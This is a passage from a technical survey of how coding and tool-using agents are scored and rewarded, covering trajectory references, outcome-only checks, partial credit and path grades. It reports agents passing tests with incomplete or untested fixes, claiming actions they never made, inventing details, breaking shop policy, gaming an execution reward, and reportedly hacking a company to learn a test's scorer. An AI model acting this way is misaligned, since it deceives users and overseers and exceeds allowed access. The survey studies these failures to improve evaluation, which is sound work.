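Researchers usually treat a coding agent's run as successful if the final program passes its tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach those passing programs, using 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They required at least five passing runs of a problem to build a reference for it, which left 47 problems and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

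A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration at the start but as verification if the agent has just edited that file. The program then merges passing runs of the same problem, always excluding the run being scored, into a prefix tree acceptor. Two steps can merge if, for example, they touch the same function, overlap in at least 30% of the lines they read or edit, or run similar searches with different tools.

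Sahoo and colleagues compute two scores from this reference, both out of 100. They use the combined score to tell passing runs from failing ones:

$$f = 0.20\,s_{\text{align}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{cover}} + 0.30\,s_{\text{coher}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{time}}$$

- Alignment measures how well the run's steps match the reference in roughly the right order.
- Coverage is the share of the reference's steps that the run matches in any order.
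- Coherence is the share of changes of stage that go forward, for example from implementation to verification, reduced when the agent blindly repeats an action.
- The time profile compares the mix of labels at the beginning, middle and end of the run with the reference's mix.

They chose the weights on a separate set of 278 runs. To grade the passing runs, they use a different quality score:

$$q = 0.25\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{coher}} + 0.18\,s_{\text{stages}} + 0.12\,s_{\text{flow}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{align}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{outcome}}$$

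Here $s_{\text{path}}$ is the coverage of the best-matching path, $s_{\text{stages}}$ is the share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once, and $s_{\text{flow}}$ is the similarity between the two sequences of labels. Every passing run gets 10 points for its outcome. Passing runs with at least 70 points are "Ideal", those with at least 47 but less than 70 are "Solid", and those with less than 47 are "Lucky Passes".

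By this measure, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were Ideal, 785 were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, at 77.3%, but 18.7% of its passes were Lucky. A set of rules sorted the Lucky Passes into five kinds, without human labels:

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Runs | What the agent did |
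|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | made a quick fix and never tested it |
| Brute force | 42 | repeated itself or went in circles until something passed |
| Incomplete | 41 | made a partial fix that the tests didn't catch |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | searched at length without focus |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | took a different approach from the reference |

A Lucky Pass may still be in the acceptable set. The 47 brute-force and over-exploring runs are mostly like run F, clumsy but possibly correct. The unverified fixes are like run C if the task requires testing, but otherwise may be acceptable. If the rules identified the incomplete fixes correctly, those runs are false acceptances by the tests.

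Passing runs on the same problem in a Python library can differ widely. GPT-4o located the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and scored 88. Claude Opus 4.6 made an edit without testing it and scored 33. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but apparently never edited the library, and it scored 32. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching, also apparently without an edit, and scored 22. Because these last two runs also passed, either the tests couldn't detect the bug or the logs are missing the agents' edits.

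### Whether merging helps

Sahoo and colleagues also compared their combined score with a simpler method, which checks a run against every available passing run separately and keeps the best match. The simpler method separated passing from failing runs better, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.766 for the merged reference. Some of the difference may come from having more runs to compare with, since the merged references normally contain only five. Coherence, which doesn't use the reference, reached 0.728 on its own, so the comparison with known solutions added fairly little.

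They prefer the merged reference because it shows where a run left the known paths and which steps were wasted, while the best match gives only a single number. That is a good reason when a developer wants to understand a failure, but a weaker one when the result is used as a reward and has to be correct.

The merged references also missed many valid solutions. About 53% of the passing runs were coherent but matched the structure of the reference poorly, and a strict membership test would probably have rejected many of these runs. Most of them still count as Solid because the quality score also includes coherence, but the 15 divergent runs were Lucky Passes. In one of them, an agent reproduced a bug, fixed it in an unusual way and verified the fix, but scored only 37. Without these 15 runs, the share of Lucky Passes falls to 9.4%. However, the rules label a run divergent when it fits none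 of the other four groups, so some of the 15 may be less sound than that example.

Merging more runs didn't clearly solve the problem. In the pilot data, the average AUROC was 0.749 with two runs per reference, fell to 0.670 with four and rose to 0.777 with five. But with five, the references for some problems became too large to score, and only 31 of 41 samples remained. AUROC was even higher with six or more runs, which Sahoo and colleagues attribute to the same loss of difficult cases. They varied both the choice of runs and the merging order on only one problem, where the choice of runs explained 64% of the variation in AUROC.

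Bad runs in the reference affected the results less than the calculation for essential states would suggest. On 30 of the 47 problems, the passing runs included at least one Lucky Pass that could end up in a reference. In a later check with newly built references, the Lucky share was 8.3%, and it rose to 9.2% when all Lucky Passes were removed from the references. Adding one bad path to the reference changes a graded score only slightly, but it can completely remove a requirement from a yes-or-no check for essential states. The later check also shows how much the 10.7% figure depends on which runs go into the references.

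### Learned sets in training

All the results so far concern judging or monitoring finished runs, or predicting what an agent will do next. None of these three groups trained an agent by rewarding runs that belong to a learned set. For future work, Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their quality score as a reward and testing whether high-scoring runs make better training examples than randomly chosen passing ones.

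Using a learned set as a reward could cause problems that don't show up in evaluation. Suppose 10% of an agent's correct runs use the name search. The probability that five randomly chosen correct runs all lack it is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. In that case, training with a prefix tree built from those five runs would suppress the name search, as strict matching does. If the developer later rebuilt the set from the agent's newer runs, the search would be even more likely to be missing.

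Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use successful runs in training without letting them decide what counts as success. The environment still gives each run its reward, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. Their method, TASPO, then uses the successful runs in the group to decide which steps of each run deserve more of the credit or blame:

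1. A separate language model reads the group's successful runs and writes short pieces of guidance, such as a condition for taking an action. It must quote the steps that support each piece, and its instructions warn against turning one run into a mandatory plan.
2. For each run in the group, the model keeps the guidance that fits what happened in that run. Guidance supported only by the run itself doesn't count.
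3. The agent's model computes how likely it was to choose each of its actions, once with the guidance and once without. If the guidance makes an action more likely, the action has support.
4. Each step's advantage is multiplied by a weight that depends on its support compared with the run's other steps.

Let $A$ be the run's advantage and $d_t$ the support for step $t$ minus the run's average. With the default settings, the weight is

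$$w_t = 1 + 0.2\,(q_t - \bar{q}), \qquad q_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(A)\,d_t}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q_t$ over the run. The weights average 1 and stay between 0.6 and 1.4.

Run C got an advantage of −1.41 under the hand-written rule for calls. The guidance drawn from successful runs in its group is to read the policy before an exchange. If this guidance gives the order lookup a support of +0.5, the premature exchange −0.5 and the other steps 0, the lookup's advantage becomes −1.20 and the exchange's becomes −1.62. Training then discourages the premature exchange more than the harmless lookup, although it still discourages both.

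Because the weights are always positive, they can't change the sign of an advantage, so the method still penalizes a run that was wrongly scored as a failure. If strict matching gives run B an advantage of −0.71, each step of B ends up between −0.43 and −0.99. If no run in the group succeeds, the method has no successful run to guide the weights and is the same as ordinary GRPO.

Yang and colleagues trained three small models on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), web shopping and questions that require searching. Across the nine combinations, TASPO scored an average of 10.6 points higher than GRPO with the same number of runs and updates. The gains ranged from 1.2 points on search questions to 27.4 on household tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the household tasks, they also varied the source of the guidance:

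| Guidance used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 74.2% |
| General description of the skill | 76.9% |
| A random successful run | 79.2% |
| The most similar successful run | 81.1% |
| Guidance from successful runs, checked against each run | 86.3% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to learned sets. Showing the model a whole successful run, even a similar one, helped less than extracting what successful runs had in common with the situation at hand. Part of the benefit may come from using a separate language model to write the guidance, which GRPO doesn't do. Replacing that model with either of two others changed the success rate by less than a point, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the small model could write its own guidance.

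The paper also looks unfinished. It leaves two settings blank in the main text and describes the sources of its main results as "pending final-run verification". One competing method has identical scores for two models on all the search and shopping tests, which is probably a copying error. The paper also reports TASPO's success rate on the household tasks as 86.3% in one comparison and 87.9% in another, without explaining the difference.

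## Scoring only the outcome

Outcome-only scoring checks the result of a run and ignores the steps that led to it. Its acceptable set is the widest in common use because it includes every path to the right result. The developer doesn't have to list acceptable step orders, name interchangeable tools or collect successful runs to learn from. The drawback is that it also accepts bad paths that reach the right result.

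### Final states and tests

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, describe how τ-bench does this. Each task comes with one correct sequence of tool calls, and running it produces a target state of the database. A run passes if it ends in an equivalent state. If $s_T(\tau)$ is the final state of run $\tau$ and $s^*$ is the target, the written set is

$$\hat{S} = \{\tau : s_T(\tau) = s^*\}$$

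So τ-bench still needs a reference trajectory, but it uses only the end of it. The benchmark can also check for particular actions or messages, though Keren and colleagues note that these checks don't count toward the main reward in most tasks.

The program compares the two states by computing a hash, a short code, from the whole database in each state. Identical databases have the same hash, and changing a single field almost certainly changes the hash. A run with one wrong field therefore fails, with no more credit than a run that did nothing useful.

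For coding agents, the outcome is the finished program. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch and runs the project's tests. Each test checks one behavior, such as returning a certain value for a certain input, so patches with very different code can all pass. Tests tend to err by passing faulty patches, because they miss any behavior their author didn't think of, while comparing whole databases tends to err by rejecting good runs over fields that don't matter.

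In the jacket task, every run except D leaves a green jacket on the order. D earns 0 and the others earn 1, which gives D an advantage of −2.24 and each of the others +0.45. B and F, which strict matching discouraged, now count as successes, but C, which skipped the policy, and E, which promised a refund, do too. Searching E's reply for a required fact wouldn't help, because the reply includes the fact that a green jacket is coming.

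The advantages sum to +0.45 for skipping the policy lookup and −0.45 for making it. This difference is due to chance, because the only failed run in this group was one that read the policy. Over many similar groups, the two sums would average about the same, so training would neither encourage nor discourage reading the policy.

Outcome-only scoring tolerates messy paths, which is useful when a mistake does no lasting damage. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests ways of checking an agent's work before it takes effect. Deliberately repeating calls changed the required outcome in nine executions and left it intact in 27. A rule that rejected any run with a tool error threw out 21 runs in which the agent had recovered and reached the correct outcome. It also missed every repeated call that changed the outcome.

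### When success is too rare to learn from

The model learns nothing from a group of runs that all fail, and such groups are more common on long tasks because every step has to go right. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the check on the final answer but adds partial credit for failed attempts, without using a reference trajectory. The credit comes from running the tool calls and from each tool's schema, which lists its name, parameters and data types.

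| Part of the reward | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | a program can parse the plan |
| Schema | 0 to 3 | one point each for valid tool names, parameters and data types |
| Execution | 0 or 1 | every call runs without an error |
| Answer | 0 or 5 | the final output matches the expected answer |

Each mismatch subtracts a quarter of a point, with a minimum of zero for parameters and for data types. One invalid tool name reduces the whole schema score to 0. Dividing the total by 10 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

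Suppose the model writes three wrong plans for the same query. The first names a tool that doesn't exist, the second has two wrong parameters and doesn't run, and the third runs but returns the wrong answer. Outcome-only scoring gives all three the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. TIER scores them 0.1, 0.35 and 0.5, which gives advantages of −1.31, +0.20 and +1.11 and pushes the model toward plans that at least run.

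The same numbers show a risk, since the plan with the largest advantage is still wrong. The answer is worth half the total because Kulkarni and colleagues found that with a lower weight on it, the model learned to write valid plans with wrong answers and training stalled.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on their own benchmark, DepthBench, which has 163 handmade tools and 1,710 queries that need between zero and six calls. A query needs zero calls when no available tool can answer it, and the correct response is to state that. The tools used in testing don't appear in training. The model writes all its calls in one response, with placeholders for results that aren't available yet, so DepthBench tests planning, whereas the jacket task involves back-and-forth interaction.

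The next table gives the percentage of queries answered correctly. The outcome-only reward also checked the format, and the two rows below ToolRL add one part of TIER to it.

| Training reward | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 76.47 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 98.04 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 92.16 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
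| Outcome and execution | 98.04 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome and schema | 98.04 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 98.04 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |

Outcome-only training had this result because the untrained model solved none of the tasks with two or more steps, leaving almost no success to reinforce. Kulkarni and colleagues sampled eight responses per query. Even if the model had succeeded 1% of the time, 92% of these groups of eight would have contained no success.

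Outcome-only training might have worked better from a stronger starting point. With three worked examples in the prompt and no training, the same model solved 72.12% of the two-step queries and 50.25% of the six-step ones. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report outcome-only training from that setup. Cheng and colleagues' agent, which succeeded about a quarter of the time before training, improved with training.

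Adding the execution check without the schema check worsened performance on one-step queries. The training logs showed that this happened because the model sent most queries to a few tools that reliably ran, earning the execution point while answering incorrectly. With all four parts, TIER scored at least 93% overall under each of three training algorithms, though with one of them it scored only 70% on six-step queries.

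### Why the reference-based reward failed too

Kulkarni and colleagues blame ToolRL's failure on its partial credit for matching a reference, which penalizes valid alternatives. They argue that the problem is worse on longer tasks because those have more valid alternatives. Run B showed that such penalties do occur, but they can't fully explain the failure here.

ToolRL's reward already fails at two steps, where there are few alternative paths. If the second call needs the result of the first, only one order works, and two independent calls have only two possible orders. Accuracy also rises from 14.74% at two steps to 24.44% at four, whereas it should fall if alternative paths explained the failure.

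The row for outcome and schema is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. That reward uses no reference, so it can't penalize a valid alternative for being different, yet its results are nearly the same as ToolRL's at every depth of two or more steps. A more likely cause is that neither reward gives separate credit for calls that run without an error, although adding that credit without the schema check didn't solve the problem either.

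Results on another benchmark, NestFUL, support the same conclusion. NestFUL counts a plan as correct only if it runs and exactly matches the recorded solution. A model that had learned to copy references at the expense of alternatives should do well on this test. The ToolRL-trained model matched 47.6% of the solutions, and the TIER-trained model matched 68.4%.

The training itself may have gone wrong. The model trained with ToolRL's reward scored far below the untrained one on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whereas the models Qian and colleagues trained improved on it. They used different models and data, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

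| Training | BFCL overall | Multi-turn tasks | Recognizing that no tool applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.31 | 33.38 | 79.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.47 | 19.25 | 90.33 |
| ToolRL | 37.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Outcome only | 66.30 | 34.00 | 83.56 |
| TIER | 68.92 | 39.12 | 87.65 |

TIER's advantage over outcome-only training varied widely by benchmark. Its overall accuracy was 32 points higher on DepthBench but less than three points higher on BFCL, where outcome-only training still beat no training.

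The figures for the longest DepthBench tasks come from very few queries. Judging from the percentages, the validation set seems to have ten queries with five steps and ten with six, so 90% means nine out of ten, which is still clearly different from none. But Kulkarni and colleagues report only one result per reward and don't show how much results vary between runs. In their tests, one training algorithm's reward stayed flat for hundreds of training steps before suddenly rising, so a partial reward might do better in another run.

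TIER was tested on only one model size, with tools that always gave the same result for the same call. The paper also acknowledges that TIER assumes the agent can try things cheaply and safely during training, which isn't true of a live shop.

TIER also needs a known answer for every training query. When Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to two larger public datasets that lacked tool outputs, they had to count a call as correct if its required arguments matched the recorded ones, so the answer check again depended on a reference trajectory. Training on those datasets gave lower BFCL scores (64.66 and 63.02) than training on DepthBench.

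Grading failures more finely also doesn't lower the scores of bad runs that reach the right result. On the six jacket runs, TIER would give D 0.5, because its calls all work but produce the wrong order, and it would give the other five 1. Because the group has only two distinct scores, the advantages are the same as before, −2.24 for D and +0.45 for the rest, including C and E.

### Right results from bad runs

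Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often runs like C and E pass on τ-bench. They call such a run a corrupt success: it ends in the correct state but breaks a rule on the way or misinforms the customer. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged every run on six yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
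- Were its statements about the policy accurate?
- Did what it claimed to have done match its tool calls?
- Did it report the data it had read correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer every direct question, or explain why not?

A success counts as clean only if the answer to all six questions is yes. The table's last column shows the share of τ-bench's successes with at least one no answer.

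| Model | Tasks | τ-bench success rate | Clean success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The clean rates change the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking by τ-bench's measure but loses to it when only clean successes count. Requiring four clean successes in a row lowers GPT-5's retail score from 58% to 24%, and no model scores higher under that requirement.

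Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 corrupt successes that the judge flagged on the airline tasks and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. This check could find false alarms but not violations the judge had missed, so the true rates may be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the lowest rates, so those verdicts may be biased.

A single fault, minor or serious, is enough to make a run "corrupt". Most of the violations on the airline tasks concerned what the agent said, as in run E. Actions that broke the policy, as in run C, made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 got refund amounts wrong and invented flight details.

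*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for C's fault, in which an agent makes a change without a required check but still reaches the right state. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), it found this fault in 8% to 17% of state-changing calls on τ²-bench's airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports higher rates for a standard agent without added safeguards. In the agent's passing runs, 25.4% of the changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks were made without at least one of the reads that the policy required beforehand. Software derived the list of required reads from the policy, so these figures would be too high if the list included reads that the policy doesn't require.

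Agents can also act entirely outside the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Outcome-only scoring can partly address run C by varying the tasks. C passes because the policy happens to allow the exchange. Suppose the policy forbids it in one task out of ten. The correct final state in that task is an unchanged order, so an agent that exchanges the jacket without reading the policy fails, while one that reads it and refuses can pass. An agent can't tell which tasks forbid the exchange without reading the policy, so if it skips the policy it scores at most 0.9 on average, while if it reads and follows the policy it can score 1. Training would then favor reading the policy, though only one task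 in ten would provide the signal.

State checks are good at catching forbidden changes of this kind. Im had two people label 120 runs on τ²-bench, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database against policy. In one of Im's examples, an airline agent cancelled a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The conversation was polite and smooth, and an LLM judge passed it despite the wrong final state. That judge passed at least 10 of the 11 runs. A simple program that checked only whether the database had changed when no change was expected caught all 11.

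When a task expects no change to the database, an agent can pass by doing nothing. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found a τ²-bench run in which a customer asked to return two orders and the agent handed the conversation to a human without trying. The run passed because the database stayed unchanged, which matched the target. Cao and colleagues found other accidental successes, in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

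Some harmful actions, such as making a false promise or looking at a stranger's file, leave the final database state unchanged, so varying the tasks doesn't help detect them.

### Good runs that fail the check

Outcome-only scoring accepts any path, but it can still reject a correct run if the expected result is wrong or isn't the only right one.

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review runs on 112 retail tasks from τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 11, and eight of those were false rejections. In the paper's main example, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The paper lists this as a retail task, although it is plainly an airline task. The remaining flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The agent made all five expected calls, and the final database matched the target. The run still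 failed because the scoring program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

They also examined 25 failures on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 20 of which were reported as mismatches between the final state and the expected one. Some of these agents had left out a required action, but others failed over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

Ambiguous rules cause a deeper problem, because two different final states can both be defensible. τ³-bench, a later release of the benchmark, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that seven of these had expected answers that weren't uniquely correct. The revision rewrote the instructions or the answers but not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with one permitting a workaround that the other refuses.

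Tests on code can also misjudge outcomes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, since models solve those more often. But their tests may accept incomplete fixes, like some of the Lucky Passes.

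A flawed test can bring back the faults of strict matching. If a test requires specific wording for an error message that the problem description doesn't give, only patches that happen to use that wording pass, and training penalizes the rest.

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how a faulty outcome check might harm training. They had a language model generate 1,000 simulated services, along with code that compares each service's database before and after a run. They then trained agents with three versions of the reward. The first used only the code, the second used only an LLM judge that read the run, and the third also gave the judge the code's findings. The table shows the agents' success rates on τ²-bench.

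| Model size | Untrained | LLM judge only | Code only | Judge with the code's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 15.83% | 15.65% | 14.93% | 22.57% |
| 8 billion | 26.44% | 26.44% | 29.59% | 33.45% |
| 14 billion | 36.69% | 31.03% | 29.50% | 39.03% |

With the code-only reward, two of the three models ended up worse than before training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false rejections when a simulated service malfunctions. This is plausible because LLM reviewers found bugs in at least 74 of 100 sampled services. But the combined reward also gave 0.1 for partly finished tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false rejections. On BFCL, the code-only reward improved all three models.

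A program can avoid some false rejections by checking only the facts that matter instead of comparing whole databases. For example, it can check whether the order now contains a green jacket and no other order has changed. If a request has two acceptable results, the program can accept either.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, using an LLM judge only for qualities that code can't check, such as tone. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were all false rejections. But the team designed both the tasks and the checks, so a benchmark with messier tasks might not match expert judgment as closely.

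### When the outcome is enough

Outcome-only scoring suits tasks where the path can't do harm. An agent that writes a sorting program in a sealed test environment can try ten bad versions and delete them, so only the version it submits needs to be scored. The tests still have to be thorough enough to fail any program that doesn't sort correctly.

The agent must also succeed often enough to learn. With eight runs per group, 10% of groups contain no successful run if the agent succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time. A developer can raise the starting success rate with worked examples or easier tasks, or add partial credit as TIER does.

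Two easy trials can expose many faults in the check. An agent that does nothing should fail, except on tasks where refusing is correct, and several correct runs that took different paths should all pass. Yao and colleagues' repeated runs of each retail task served the purpose of the second trial. Both trials are worth repeating during training, because the agent may find ways to pass that no earlier run used.

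When the path matters, the developer can sometimes move a rule into the environment. If the exchange tool were disabled until the agent had read the policy, run C would end with a blue jacket on the order and fail the state check. The shop could also log every file the agent opens and count that log as part of the final state, although the check would then, in effect, be grading the path. Neither change would catch run E, in which the database is correct but the customer expects a refund that won't arrive.

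## Grading the quality of the path

Runs A and F earn the same membership reward. A developer who wants the shorter run to score higher can add a path grade, a number for how well the agent worked, based for example on wasted calls, missing steps or broken rules. (Sahoo and colleagues' quality score is a grade of this kind.)

A grade ranks runs but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable, as a membership reward does. A developer can turn grades into a set of acceptable runs by picking a cutoff and accepting every run that reaches it. But this gives the right set only if every acceptable run has a higher grade than every unacceptable one, which is often not true when grades reward efficiency.

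### Sub-tasks solved against calls made

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained agents on generated questions that break down into smaller questions with known answers. The reward counts how many of these sub-tasks the agent solves and how many calls it makes, without prescribing a sequence. If the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of $n$ sub-tasks with $c$ tool calls, then

$$r = \frac{\hat{n}}{n}, \qquad p = \frac{\hat{n}}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{2pr}{p + r} = \frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

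Here $r$ is recall, $p$ is precision and $R$ is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score. (A small constant added to $c$ prevents division by zero.)

The jacket task can be split into five sub-tasks, one for each needed call, and the agent can solve each with any call that does the job. B then scores 1, like A and E, because a name search counts as much as an email search. C still scores 0.89, D 0.80 and F 0.71, as they did when compared with run A on precision and recall. So F still ranks last, below C, which skips the policy, and D, which sends a black jacket. In a group of all six runs, the advantage is −1.67 for F, −0.90 for D and −0.10 for C.

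The same thing happens on most tasks. On a task with $n$ sub-tasks, an agent that skips one sub-task and makes no extra calls loses $1/(2n-1)$, while an agent that solves everything with two extra calls loses $1/(n+1)$. The second loss is larger whenever a task has more than two sub-tasks. No cutoff separates good runs from bad ones either, because a good run's grade falls toward 0 as the agent adds harmless lookups.

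Giving recall more weight helps up to a point. The usual weighted version of the F1 score is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\hat{n}}{\beta^2 n + c}$$

which equals the reward above when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 2$, F scores 0.86 and C scores 0.83, so the order is right. But a correct run with six extra calls instead of four would score 0.81 and rank below C again.

Tian and colleagues also trained with each half of the reward alone, keeping all other settings the same. With recall only, which doesn't penalize extra calls, the number of turns per run grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision only, which doesn't penalize missing calls, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later on. In the jacket task, for example, an agent that looks up the customer and then stops has a precision of 1. Training with the full F1 reward stayed stable.

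On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, this training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 48.50% after supervised fine-tuning to 58.13%, and the 32-billion-parameter model from 52.13% to 64.25%. The average number of steps per request went from 3.1 to 3.2 for the smaller model and stayed at 3.1 for the larger one, so the gains didn't come from shorter runs. In the experiments, the F1 reward worked better than precision or recall alone, but it wasn't compared with a reward for the outcome alone.

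### Sum, gate and maximum

A developer who wants the right result as well as a tidy path has to combine two scores. The simplest way is to add them. In EnvFactory, Xu and colleagues used

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match a reference trajectory, $R_{\text{state}}$ checks the final database and $P_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for long runs. To make the reference, they generated several candidate runs, chose the best one, removed its redundant calls and marked the arguments whose values don't matter.

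They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The best peak accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard was 41.38%, at $\alpha = 0.5$, and using only the reference match or only the final state gave worse results. The paper also reports 41.38% as the multi-turn score of Qwen3-4B trained without supervised fine-tuning, up from 33.50% before training. On τ²-bench, however, the 4B and 8B models trained this way did slightly worse than the untrained ones. The evidence for adding the two scores is therefore limited to one benchmark, and choosing the peak of each training run makes small differences less reliable.

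A sum lets a good path make up for a wrong result. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the F1 grade as the path score, D earns 0.40 for sending the wrong jacket. A gate prevents this by paying for the path only when the answer is right. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a model that uses a search engine and runs code, with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid and } R_{\text{ans}} = 0 \\ R_{\text{ans}} + \alpha R_{\text{traj}} & \text{if the format is valid and } R_{\text{ans}} > 0 \end{cases}$$

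$R_{\text{ans}}$ measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the expected one, so a wrong answer that shares a single word with the right one also opens the gate. A second model, the scoring model, produces $R_{\text{traj}}$. Gong and colleagues had a language model repair poor runs, then trained the scoring model to rate each repaired run above the original.

Across four benchmarks, the agent averaged 34.95% with the path grade and 28.97% without it. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the agent solved seven problems (23.33%) with the path grade and one (3.33%) without it. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 1.3 points. It's also unclear whether the path grade was the only change, because the scores without it are identical to those of a baseline that, according to the text, also lacks the repaired runs.

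Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, used a maximum, so that an agent with a good strategy of its own doesn't lose credit for departing from the reference. The agent first writes a plan and then searches for the answer. A language model judges the run in two ways:

$$S_{\text{self}} = q \cdot \frac{e}{m} \cdot \frac{e}{c}, \qquad S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{v}{n} \cdot \frac{v}{c}, \qquad R_{\text{path}} = \max(S_{\text{self}}, S_{\text{ref}})$$

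The first score measures how well the agent follows its own plan, where $q$ is the judge's rating of the plan (from 0.2 to 1.2), $m$ is the number of planned steps, $e$ is the number of those steps the agent carried out, and $c$ is the number of actions. The second score measures how much of a reference plan the agent covers, where $n$ is the number of steps in the reference plan and $v$ is the number the agent completed, in any order. The total reward weights the path at 0.3, the answer at 0.6 and the format at 0.1.

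On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% with both scores. Its average fell to 42.0% without the reference and to 44.2% without the agent's own plan, while an earlier method that rewards only the answer reached 39.6%. Both scores are therefore useful, but Xia and colleagues didn't compare the maximum of the two scores with their average.

Their reward also gives partial credit to wrong answers, which raised the average from 44.8% to 47.3%. But partial credit can put a half-right answer above a right one. Without the format points, a correct answer with a path score of 0.1 gets 0.63, while a half-right answer with a perfect path and a perfect reasoning rating gets 0.66.

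Taking the maximum of two scores can correct for one that is too low, but not for one that is too high. If the agent in C plans only the four steps it takes and the judge rates that plan as good, $S_{\text{self}}$ is 1, even though the plan omits reading the policy. If the agent in F plans five steps and takes nine, both of its scores are 0.56. F can match C by including its rechecks in the plan, but it can score higher than C only if the judge gives C's plan a lower rating. The ranking therefore depends on whether the judge has access to the shop's requirement that the agent read the policy.

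### Penalizing forbidden steps

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewards the outcome and adds a separate penalty for actions that break a rule. At each step, a program checks the action against the state of the environment. A forbidden action receives a penalty of $\lambda$, and an action that meets an outstanding requirement receives a bonus of $\beta$. In the jacket task, the program would penalize an exchange made before the policy lookup and give credit for the lookup. Because the penalty applies to the tokens of the forbidden call, training discourages C's exchange without discouraging the useful lookups before it.

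On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke a rule in nearly every run. One of those rules, which C also breaks, was to read before making a change. Agents trained with the penalties and credits broke almost no rules and still solved most tasks.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer. The program flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

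| Measure | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
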